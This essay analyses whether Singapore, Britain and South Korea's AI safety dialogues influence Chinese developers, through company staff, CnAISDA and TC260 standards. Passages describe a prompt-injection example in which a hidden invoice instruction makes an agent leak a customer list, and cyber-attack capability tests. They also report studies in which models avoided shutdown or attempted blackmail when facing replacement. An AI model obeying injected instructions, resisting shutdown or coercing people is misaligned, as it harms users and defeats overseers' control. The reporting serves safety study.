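# Scientific dialogues hosted by middle powers and their influence on Chinese AI developers

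## The hosts, the Chinese companies and the meaning of leverage

Since 2023, a few middle powers have brought Chinese and Western scientists together to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Singapore has held two scientific exchanges, Britain commissioned an international assessment of the evidence, South Korea hosted a summit of governments and companies, and the Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio leads much of the writing. The participants agree on lists of risks and on research that deserves funding. Chinese companies publish some of the most capable downloadable AI models, and what they test, release or hold back affects people in other countries. Observers disagree about whether the meetings influence these companies. Some think the hosts reach them directly, through staff who attend. Others think ideas reach them through Chinese scientists and the Chinese state. Sceptics think the hosts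 get to know Chinese academics but gain no influence over the companies.

### Middle powers and their meetings

A middle power is a state, other than the United States or China, with diplomatic, scientific or market weight. The most important here are Singapore, Britain, Canada and South Korea. They usually act as conveners, hosting, paying for or staffing a meeting or joint report without being a party to any bargain made there.

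Diplomats classify meetings by who attends and in what capacity. In official talks, or Track I, participants speak for their governments and can commit them. The United States and China held Track I talks on AI in Geneva, which *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts as a sign of progress between the two countries. Track II is unofficial dialogue among private experts, who speak for themselves. Track 1.5 is also unofficial, but some officials attend.

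The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published two guides to such meetings. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) hoped that the meetings would make influential people in AI better informed and more concerned about safety, and prepare the ground for formal cooperation, such as a treaty. Their model was the "epistemic community", a network of experts from different countries who agree on what their own institutions should do and then press for it at home. Such networks seem to have helped nuclear arms control. Each side may also skip safety measures because it expects the other to skip them. A public statement after the meeting weakens that expectation by showing that experts in both countries worry about the same risks.

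Their advice also explains why middle powers make natural hosts. Guest and colleagues recommended a fairly neutral location and named Singapore and Switzerland, which are on reasonable terms with both Washington and Beijing. They also favoured inviting people from third countries, so that neither participants nor outsiders would see the event purely as a contest between two rivals. They advised organisers to encourage joint inquiry rather than negotiation. Participants in such a meeting have nothing to trade, so any effect on a company must come from persuasion.

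Even in a Track II meeting, Chinese participants are likely to have closer ties to their government than American participants do. Guest and colleagues expected this to limit what Chinese participants could say and to affect how others interpreted them. Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings on nuclear weapons. Such ties could both hinder and help a host who hopes to reach companies, because guarded participants say less but may relay the discussion to people with authority at home.

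Meetings can also do harm. Talk of powerful AI may excite participants more than it worries them. People at home may accuse participants of dealing improperly with an adversary, which would damage the careers of those most concerned about safety. Technical knowledge may also leak, a problem that *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) examines more closely. Some safety methods also make a model more useful, so explaining them to a rival may help it build a better product. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it. Participants can also reveal how advanced their country's or company's systems are just by discussing where it invests, so developers may be wary of sending employees. Guest and Williams proposed safer topics, including developers' own practices, such as risk assessment before release, tests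 for dangerous capabilities and outside audits. These are also the practices a host would most want a company to adopt, so secrecy need not keep company staff out of the most important discussions.

Three venues come up repeatedly.

Singapore's International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety first met in April 2025 and produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. The aim was to identify technical research that experts broadly agree is valuable, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's web page *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The second exchange, on 18 and 19 May 2026, drew more than 100 participants from 13 countries, according to the new edition of the consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). A few employees of Chinese companies contributed to that edition. Because staff of government bodies took part, the exchange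 is closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

The International AI Safety Report assesses what scientists know about the risks of general-purpose AI. The British government commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chairs it, and 29 governments back it. The Singapore Consensus complements it with a research agenda.

At the AI Seoul Summit, an official meeting in May 2024, China did not join the governments' statement, but the Chinese developer Zhipu joined the voluntary company pledges known as the Seoul Commitments.

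### The Chinese developers and their distance from the frontier

The Chinese developers are companies that train large general-purpose models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet companies, while DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, which now trades as Z.ai, are younger and smaller. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the number of Chinese firms with competitive models in the dozens, against a handful in the United States. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and Zhipu out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field only in June 2026, and by the end of that month its model was among the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Hosts therefore have difficulty deciding whom to invite. Three invitations would cover most of the American frontier, but three in China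 would leave out most of the field. The Chinese companies that lead next year may also include some that have no model today.

Estimates of how far these companies trail the best American models range from about two months to about eight. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model, one whose developer keeps the parameters private, first matched a downloadable model's score on a common index. Government testers run their own tasks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested a DeepSeek model in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has concentrated on hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI gathers its own estimates in *Open-weight models*.

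| Model and developer | Ability measured | Distance behind the closed frontier | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek | General | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, Zhipu | General | About 6 months (similar to a US model of December 2025) | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, Zhipu | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3, Zhipu | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | General | 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November; 93 days on 3 December | Raschka |

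The testers used different measures, so the rows do not show a trend. UK AISI did compare models over time and found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed. It had been between 6 and 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be closer to the frontier than Raschka's figure suggests. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported a different index, on which only one American model scored higher when Kimi launched in October. But American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The Chinese companies also keep up with far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

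### Why release decisions matter abroad

Most of the models in these comparisons are open-weight. Anyone can download their parameters (the numbers that training produces), and the developer cannot recall the model or control its later use. Chinese open models accounted for about 41% of worldwide downloads over a year, according to data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, cited in Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026).

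Safeguards give limited protection once a model's weights are public. CAISI pointed out in its work on GLM-5.2 that a user who runs a private copy can get around them. In CAISI's tests, the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building software attacks, even with its safeguards in place. By July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded company would be a harder target, but many real organisations are not well guarded.

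South Korea, one of the middle powers, has already had trouble of this kind. Over a few days in the autumn of 2026, someone broke into several of its largest banks and other financial institutions. A joint report by two US congressional committees cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report treats Chinese models as a strategic threat.

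A developer can therefore act alone only until it publishes the weights. In August 2026 Zhipu announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By October researchers at Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

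### Whom the companies answer to

A Chinese developer has to satisfy several parties, and Beijing has the most direct authority. The State Council, China's cabinet, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which favours publishing model weights. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Such an order would override the judgement of a company's engineers about when to release a model.

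The state is also among the companies' investors. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading developers run heavy losses with support from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Zhipu also has public shareholders. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and had reached $65 billion by July, on revenue of $105 million in 2025. That valuation depends on growth, so shareholders will notice if Zhipu postpones a model.

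Chinese AI developers have hundreds of millions of customers at home. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 155 million weekly users, according to Huxiu. Customers abroad choose Chinese models for their price and the freedom to adapt them. Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. The congressional investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, to learn why American firms adopt Chinese models. Users who download weights for free have little to bargain with. But newer licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and those users can ask for safety tests during the negotiations. The host of a scientific meeting has no such bargaining position, so it has to work through one of these parties or the company's own staff.

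### Access, influence and leverage

Access is being able to talk to someone. Influence is changing what they do by persuasion or example, and leverage is changing it by giving or withholding something they want. A British official who can call a Moonshot engineer has access. If the engineer copies a safety test after seeing how a London team runs it, the British side has had influence. US limits on advanced chip exports are an attempt at leverage. Private parties can exert leverage too. ByteDance paused the worldwide launch of its video generator Seedance after film studios threatened to sue. A middle power may well have leverage over Chinese companies as a market for their products, but it would have that leverage without hosting dialogues.

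Access is easy to demonstrate, because an attendance list will do. Influence takes more proof. Anyone who says that a meeting changed a company's conduct has to establish a chain of three links:

1. People at the company meet the idea, either in the room or by another route, such as a professor who attended or a Chinese standards body.
2. The company adopts it, for instance in a written policy, a budget or a release procedure.
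3. The company's conduct changes in a way that would not have happened anyway.

An invented example shows how the chain works. Qinghe, a developer in Hangzhou, publishes the weights of its models. One of its safety engineers travels to Singapore and hears the argument for a real recommendation from Bengio and colleagues, that developers retrain a copy of a model to be harmful before release and see how dangerous it becomes. The engineer persuades Qinghe's managers to add this test to the release checklist. The next model does badly on it, so Qinghe holds back the weights for two months while it removes hazardous material from the training data and trains the model again.

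Qinghe encountered the idea, adopted it and acted on it. Whether Singapore deserves the credit depends on what else was going on. If, three months before the engineer flew out, a Chinese regulator had circulated a draft rule requiring the same test, Qinghe would have run it anyway, and the meeting would have supplied at most some advice on how to do it well. Suppose instead that no regulator, investor or customer had asked for the test, and that a rival of similar size, whose staff never came across the idea, released an equally dangerous model on schedule. That would be good evidence of influence, though not conclusive, since the two firms might differ in other ways. If Qinghe's managers had read the engineer's memo and launched on time without the test, the chain would have broken at the second link, adoption, and the host would have gained only access to one engineer.

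## The view that hosting reaches companies directly

The most hopeful view of hosting is that it influences companies through their own staff, without government orders. Its supporters accept that Singapore has no power over Alibaba or DeepSeek. They think hosting can work anyway, because some safety measures benefit the company that adopts them, and meetings help companies find out which ones do.

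### What Singapore hopes to gain

Singapore hosts the exchange partly for economic reasons. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) explained that Singapore cannot outspend the largest investors in AI, so it wants to attract companies and researchers by being a place where people trust the technology. Teo, the minister for digital development and information, called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She expects governments to prefer partners that are both capable and responsible, and she thinks companies should consider how well a country governs AI before building a research centre there. If she is right, a company with a good safety record will find it easier to win partners and customers.

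Teo also asked the companies not to treat safety as an afterthought, and to be clear about what their systems can do, where they fall short and what safeguards they have. Funders had offered money for the research projects chosen at the exchange, and she hoped the projects would "move us from dialogue to action". She acknowledged that Singapore may never control the frontier of AI development, and that small countries can influence international norms only by acting together.

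Her colleague Tan Kiat How made a similar case in September 2026 at a forum run by Business China, a non-profit that promotes ties between Singapore and China. He argued that countries could keep regulating AI differently as long as they agreed on a few practical matters, such as how to test models, when to add safeguards and how to report incidents. The aim was that "competition does not become recklessness", as Lee (2026) reported in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*.

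Officials at the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which provides the exchange's secretariat, described the 2025 consensus as a research roadmap and a "common language". In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, they recommended it to developers as well as governments.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped write the consensus, explained to Davies why companies would come, in *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*. He said OpenAI, Anthropic and others sent people to the first exchange because they wanted to share their safety concerns and could do so without sharing their "secret sauce". He thought governments were in a similar position, since none of them wants a "nuclear blow-up" in a rival's country. Both companies he named are American, and Chinese companies may or may not reason the same way.

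### Knowledge that competitors can afford to share

Tegmark's remark is a short version of an argument in *The Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that competitors have "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that a developer would gain from sharing widely. The paper compares developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but work together on safety information and standards.

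The argument holds only if sharing information does little harm to the company that shares it, and an accident at one company hurts the others. Both are true of aircraft makers. Airbus does not win orders by keeping quiet about a faulty sensor, and a crash makes passengers nervous about flying in general. Both may also be true of AI developers. A developer can describe how its agent deleted a customer's files without revealing how it trained the model, and a disaster at one company could lead to public anger and new rules that affect all of them. *The Singapore Consensus* gives three examples of information worth sharing: the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable, records of serious incidents, and lessons about which risk-management frameworks work.

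The comparison is too favorable to AI, though. Boeing and Airbus share information in an industry where regulators must certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and official investigators examine crashes, so goodwill is only part of the reason they cooperate. The 2026 edition of the consensus also makes a more modest claim than the first, defining areas of mutual interest as those where collaboration carries minimal downside. A company may agree that sharing information would do it no harm and still have too little reason to share it.

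For evidence about which areas qualify, both editions cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). They considered what could go wrong if rivals did four kinds of safety work together. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or let a hostile partner do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

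Two kinds of work came out well:

- **Verification mechanisms** are technical ways of checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. A well-designed check confirms or refutes what the company has already declared and reveals little else. Some checks are riskier, because an inspector who visits a data centre may also learn about its security.
- **Protocols** are written procedures and good practices, such as a company's safety framework or a standard form for reporting incidents. They mostly set down what all parties already know, so they give little away.

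Bucknall and colleagues considered shared infrastructure and evaluations harder areas for cooperation. A computing cluster built for safety research can also train more powerful models. To find out how dangerous a model could be, evaluators have to draw out its full abilities, and their methods may help a rival improve its own model. Tests of hacking ability can also involve national secrets. But the researchers did not rule out either area, and thought rivals could safely work together on general testing software or on tests for false and biased answers.

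The consensus omits this ranking when it cites the paper in support of a list that includes "risk evaluations" alongside verification and risk-management standards. The omission matters for Chinese developers because the evaluations that are hardest to share are the most relevant to deciding whether to publish a model's weights. In the invented example of Qinghe, the engineer came home with the idea of retraining a copy of the model to be harmful. Doing that well requires techniques that a company or government might want to keep secret. Companies can address this by agreeing on a protocol that requires the test before release but lets each company keep its methods private.

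In the early 1960s the United States gave its rival, the Soviet Union, basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both sides saw the benefit and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapon secrets. Their analysis covers only the risks of cooperation and leaves the benefits to later research. It helps to show that a Chinese and an American company could safely discuss incident reports, but it doesn't address whether either would then behave differently.

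### How a meeting could change a company

In the simplest case, staff bring methods back from a dialogue. An engineer might learn how another company contains its agents and suggest the same approach to colleagues. Useful methods do spread between rivals. Anthropic published a tool called Petri, in which one AI agent sets up realistic situations to see whether another misbehaves. Anthropic used it in a joint exercise with OpenAI, and UK AISI used it in its own tests. However, this happened without a middle power hosting a conference. *The Singapore Consensus* also doesn't commit its contributors' employers to anything, because the contributors took part as individuals.

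Companies may also compare themselves with their rivals. A manager who reads that three competitors cut off their agents' internet access by default may wonder why her own company does not. She may also find the precaution easier to approve, because she no longer fears it will put her product at a disadvantage. Guest and colleagues hoped public statements would give governments the same reassurance.

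The third possibility is that companies selling abroad want a good reputation there. Bucknall and colleagues point out that businesses work with companies in rival countries for reasons that have little to do with geopolitics, such as making their products compatible so that they can stay in a market. In payments, for example, Ant International, which grew out of the Chinese company Ant Group, is working with Mastercard, Visa and Singapore's monetary authority on common ways to identify AI agents that buy things for people. Shops and banks need to know who authorised a purchase and who is responsible if it goes wrong. Lee quoted Tan as saying that such questions "are becoming requirements for commerce".

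This is probably the strongest of the three motives, because a payments company whose agents nobody recognises will lose business. It also depends least on scientific dialogue. Ant International would need good relations with Singapore's monetary authority even if Singapore had never hosted a scientific dialogue. Teo also announced a programme to accredit independent AI testers, which could have a similar effect. Businesses that want an agent tested before they use it will then know which testers to trust, and a Chinese developer that wanted those customers would have a reason to pass the tests.

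### The Companion Report on AI agents

The best place to look for direct influence is the Companion Report on Agentic Risk Management, which came out of the second exchange. AI agents are systems that plan and act with little supervision, for example by editing files, using websites or giving work to other agents. Teo (2026) recalled in *Opening Keynote by Minister Josephine Teo* that agents were barely discussed at the time of the Paris summit in February 2025, when officials were preoccupied with DeepSeek. By May 2026 agents were spreading quickly, and participants in Singapore worked on how to manage their risks as well as on research priorities.

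The paper bases its account of company practices on research papers, product documentation and the companies' own risk frameworks. It draws official expectations from laws, standards and government guidance in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union. It treats the adoption or recommendation of the same measure by several companies or authorities as a sign of convergence. Conference participants and other experts commented on drafts, in writing and in person.

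The writers arranged the material under ten principles, following the life of an agent:

- **Design and development.** Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions its task needs. Traceable identity lets others establish which agent acted and for whom. Auditability means keeping records that allow someone to reconstruct what it did.
- **Testing and deployment.** Validated deployment requires tests that match the agent's independence and the sensitivity of its work. Adversarial resilience is the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. Multi-agent stability concerns failures that arise when agents interact, even if each is safe alone.
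- **Operation and monitoring.** Runtime assurance means checking that an agent still behaves as it did when it passed its tests. Interruptibility lets people stop it and undo its actions. Legibility makes its decisions understandable, and human oversight reserves certain decisions for people.

Each principle comes with guidance for parties such as the company that builds the agent, the business that deploys it and the cloud provider that runs it. The guidance is practical enough for an engineer to turn into a checklist.

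### Least privilege, company by company

Least privilege is an old idea in computer security. A hotel receptionist may need a key to every guest room but not to the safe. The principle is harder to apply to agents because their tasks change as they work. The Companion Report therefore recommends that an agent's permissions change with its task, and that the agent get explicit approval before it gains more. It also recommends isolating the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a mistake can do little harm.

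Suppose an accountant asks an agent to add up the invoices in a folder, and one invoice contains a hidden instruction to email the company's customer list to a stranger. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. If the agent has all of the accountant's permissions, it can open the customer list and send it. Under least privilege, the agent can only read one folder and write one spreadsheet, so it can't email the list even if the hidden instruction fools it.

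The Companion Report sets Chinese and American measures of this kind side by side. The dates are those of the documents it cites.

| Company | What it does or recommends | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rule out some actions entirely and have a person reauthorise others | 2023 |
| Google | Adjust permissions to the current task and to what the user wants | 2025 |
| Anthropic | Isolate both files and network, since an agent can use either one to escape limits on the other | 2025 |
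| Alibaba, with the American companies Cisco and Okta | A draft standard for detailed access controls, including when one agent delegates to another | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | A platform that runs many sandboxes at once and matches the isolation to the work | 2026 |
| Huawei Cloud | Run the agent OpenClaw inside a private network, and do not grant permissions with one click to save time | 2026 |
| Tencent Cloud, with CAICT | Set minimum security rules, including least privilege, before deploying an agent | March 2026 |

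Chinese and American developers do use similar safeguards. DeepSeek and Anthropic both isolate agents from the systems around them, and OpenAI's coding agent runs without network access by default. The most striking case is the technical proposal that Alibaba wrote with Cisco and Okta, since the companies come from rival countries. It fits the mutual-interest argument well because all three gain if their customers' agents can prove what they are allowed to do, and none has to reveal how it trains a model.

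However, some of these measures are more demanding than others. Anthropic and DeepSeek built isolation into their own systems, while Huawei Cloud and Tencent Cloud gave advice that customers can ignore. Huawei Cloud had good reason for its advice, because OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, ran directly on the user's machine with the user's permissions. An attacker who took over the agent could therefore take over the machine.

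### Whether convergence shows influence

The main objection to the direct view is that the Companion Report collects practices that companies had already documented, so it cannot have caused them. OpenAI published its proposal more than a year before the first exchange, and Tencent Cloud and CAICT released their guidelines seven weeks before the second. The report contains no claim to have caused these measures, and describes leading companies as having "independently converged" on isolation.

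There are simpler explanations for these measures than the first exchange in April 2025, though that meeting could in principle have played a part in the ones that came after it. Security engineers everywhere learn about least privilege, and companies that build similar agents run into similar attacks. The Chinese government was also promoting least privilege. In advice on OpenClaw published on 11 March 2026, the industry ministry told users to apply it and never to run agents with administrator rights. The guidelines from Tencent Cloud and CAICT, a think tank under the same ministry, followed 19 days later. This resembles the version of the Qinghe story in which a regulator had asked for the test before the engineer flew to Singapore.

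Comparison with rivals also puts less pressure on companies here than it could. The Companion Report gives examples of good practice but does not name companies that lack it, so a company that publishes nothing about its agents suffers no embarrassment. None of the examples comes from Moonshot or MiniMax, although Moonshot's models are among the closest to the American frontier.

Supporters of the direct view can reply that the document's value lies in the tests and standards it makes possible. Two companies might now both claim to follow least privilege but mean different things. One might ask users to approve a long list of permissions at installation, while the other narrows the agent's permissions at every step. Only the second meets the Companion Report's definition, which requires permissions to follow the task. With an agreed definition, a tester can give both agents the same invoices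 with the same hidden instruction and count how often each one leaks the customer list. Buyers can then compare the scores, and a standards body can write a minimum score into its rules.

Singapore has begun to do this kind of work. Its AI Safety Institute and South Korea's have jointly tested whether agents can complete routine tasks without leaking data, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Writing down existing knowledge can also be useful by itself. The 2026 consensus argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. If so, a document that helps slower companies catch up with better ones would be useful even if it contained nothing new.

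This reply is sound, but it shows only how a document could influence companies in future, not that one has. Someone still has to build the test, publish the scores and attach consequences to bad ones. The Companion Report sets no passing mark or deadline, and it describes its findings as exploratory. The consensus passage that mentions preventable incidents adds that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

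The approach also has a weakness with open-weight models. Least privilege protects people who deploy an agent and want it to behave. The Companion Report acknowledges that developers cannot enforce the principle alone, because whoever runs a downloaded model decides what it may do. The attacker who broke into South Korean banks, reportedly with a hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model, did not want to limit its permissions. DeepSeek could follow all ten principles in its own products without making that attack any harder. To reduce the danger, a developer would have to change what it puts into a model or withhold the weights. Those decisions can lose it users and revenue, so they are mostly not among the safety measures that competitors can share at little commercial cost.

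## The view that influence runs through Chinese scientists and the state

A company may hold back a model if a regulator requires it, even if doing so would lose it users. Some observers therefore pay less attention to company staff than to Chinese scientists who attend foreign meetings and advise their own government. On this view, a host could influence DeepSeek through these scientists and the government without meeting the company's staff.

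The route has four steps:

1. A Chinese scientist takes part in a meeting abroad or helps to write an international report.
2. Recognition abroad gives the scientist more authority at home.
3. The scientist advises a ministry or a committee that drafts standards.
4. The ministry or committee writes a rule or standard, and companies follow it.

In the Qinghe example, the retraining test would arrive as a government requirement, and the engineer could have stayed at home.

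The host takes part only in the first step and may never learn whether the others happened. The second step can also run in the opposite direction. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University who advises the State Council, chaired the body that published China's ethical norms for AI in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit. Hosts want guests like Xue because these guests already have influence, so a scientist's standing in Beijing is weak evidence that foreign meetings produced it.

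### How CnAISDA came about

The best-documented case is CnAISDA, the network that China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, uses dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents to reconstruct how the network formed. Guest also co-wrote the IAPS guides to dialogues, and Singer organises Track II meetings between American and Chinese experts. They know the people involved well, but may also be inclined to think such meetings matter.

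A small group of Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. In May 2023 several leading Chinese academics and industry figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October some of China's best-known AI scientists signed a letter in Oxford calling for coordinated work on safety. Despite considerable controversy, Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit in November, where China signed the declaration.

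Britain and the United States announced the first two government AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and some of the Chinese experts began to want one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several of them welcomed the idea in response to comments by Max Tegmark. A month later the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. It did not specify which risks it meant, but some people took the call as encouragement. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai put themselves forward, and some set up websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The government eventually settled on a network, CnAISDA, which spared it from choosing among them. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit.

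CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Tsinghua is at the centre, and CnAISDA's listed address and telephone number are there. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry with little connection to AI, was the member that most surprised Singer and colleagues. They suggested that it might be there to provide administrative support, or to speak for industrial growth among so many people concerned with safety.

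The Bletchley summit clearly influenced the form of this body, since China would hardly have built a counterpart to foreign safety institutes if none had existed. This is probably the strongest evidence that a middle power changed anything in China by hosting a summit.

However, CnAISDA has little power over companies. As of mid-2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 people. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although some of its members do. Its website appeared to exist only in English, and its Chinese name puts development before safety, the reverse of its English name. Singer and colleagues described its supporters as a minority within Chinese AI policy, and thought the network had not yet led to substantial domestic safety rules.

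Singer and colleagues saw one promising sign that the people behind CnAISDA might be influencing China's leaders. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary mentions "unprecedented risks and challenges" and calls for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo, warned publicly that summer that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. So a scientist with this concern had access to the party's top leaders. But DeepSeek had released its R1 model only three months before the session, which gave the leaders a more obvious reason to study AI than CnAISDA's launch in Paris.

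### Following one idea into a Chinese standard

The idea of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, offers a more detailed test. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024), published in *Science*, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Xue and two other Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, co-wrote it, and Tsinghua published a Chinese translation.

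The idea would have to reach companies through a body such as TC260, the committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. TC260 works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), published that September, lists the risk that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". That part of the document recommends modest remedies: developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, and AI in important sectors should have emergency controls.

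A year later TC260 issued Framework 2.0. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes its warning about control, which is almost the same as the old one. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes a new appendix that puts human control at the top of its principles. People should keep the final decision at critical stages, and "circuit breakers" and one-click controls should be available in extreme situations. TC260 also explained in more detail how terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but its remedy of keeping sensitive weapons data out of training was already in the first version.

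These documents address the same concern that Western scientists have, but in a different way. TC260 concentrates on keeping people in charge and giving them a way to switch a system off. The scientists in Singapore also want to measure how likely a system is to escape control, and Singapore AISI's 2026 edition has a separate section on assessing this. The difference matters for open-weight models because a developer can't switch off a downloaded copy, but an assessment before release might lead the developer to keep the weights private.

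The dates also limit how much influence any host can claim. The first TC260 framework preceded Singapore's first exchange by seven months, so Singapore can't have supplied the idea, though it could have contributed to the greater emphasis in version 2.0. Bletchley came early enough to have had an influence, but the norms that Xue's committee published in 2021 had already called for AI to remain under human control.

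### Which Chinese texts credit the foreign ones

TC260 attributed its first framework to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, and the framework's list of risks mentions no foreign report. In the preface to the second framework, TC260 attributed the update to technical progress "beyond expectation", meaning new reasoning models and capable open models that are cheap to run. TC260 did not credit a foreign host in either explanation.

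CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, is more open about its sources. Its guide to managing AI risk, *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), cites the Bletchley Declaration on the danger that advanced models might escape control. It also cites the *Science* paper, and it cites the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report for the point that competition may lead developers to neglect risks and release harmful products. The footnote links to a Chinese-language summary of the interim edition on the British government's website. So a document that a middle power commissioned reached an organisation that advises Chinese industry.

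It is harder to tell whether this changed CAICT's advice. The guide tells companies to consider delaying or cancelling a deployment if a high-priority risk would have serious effects and they can't reduce it soon. That resembles the Seoul Commitments, which the guide describes as a promise to set risk thresholds and pause when the danger is too great. But the same passage also tells companies to reduce some risks, accept others and insure against the rest. This is ordinary risk management, which CAICT could have found in many international standards.

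CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a successor to that guide, includes the Singapore Consensus in a survey of the Singapore government's activities. It also describes joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists under the heading of Track II dialogue. Its evidence on loss of control comes from other sources. It cites an experiment by the American group Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in 84% of runs of a test in which it faced replacement. Its suggestions for catching deceptive models draw on work by Anthropic, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British testing group.

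CAICT could read all of that work online. The Singapore project that appears among the practical recommendations is a pilot in which companies from several countries tested their AI systems under a common framework and published the results. CAICT seems to have found this pilot more useful than Singapore's list of research priorities.

In the acknowledgements, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their help, so its reports have a direct connection to developers. Yet CAICT gives loss of control low priority in its closing outlook. For the near and medium term, it wants better labels on AI-generated content, more explainable decisions, company management systems and tests for particular industries. It considers the possibility that AI might surpass people and stop serving their interests a matter for the distant future.

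Universities also pass on foreign work. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, introduced readers to the new edition within weeks of its release. Such commentaries show that Chinese experts know the foreign reports well, but they do not show that a standards committee changed a draft because of those reports.

Ideas can also change as they pass through Chinese scientists and officials. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who publicised CnAISDA's launch, used an article about it to disagree with Bengio over open-weight models. Bengio had warned that publishing the weights of ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu accepted that such models may be easier to misuse, but argued that openness helps people find problems. Chinese companies affect other countries more on this safety question than on any other,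 and Fu, one of the best-connected people in the dialogue, took the companies' side.

TC260 did shift its position on open models somewhat. Sheehan and Singer called Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of these models' risks, including that criminals could use them to train malicious models. However, the framework's only proposed remedy was more assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it, which a developer could support and still publish everything.

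### Which rules bind the companies

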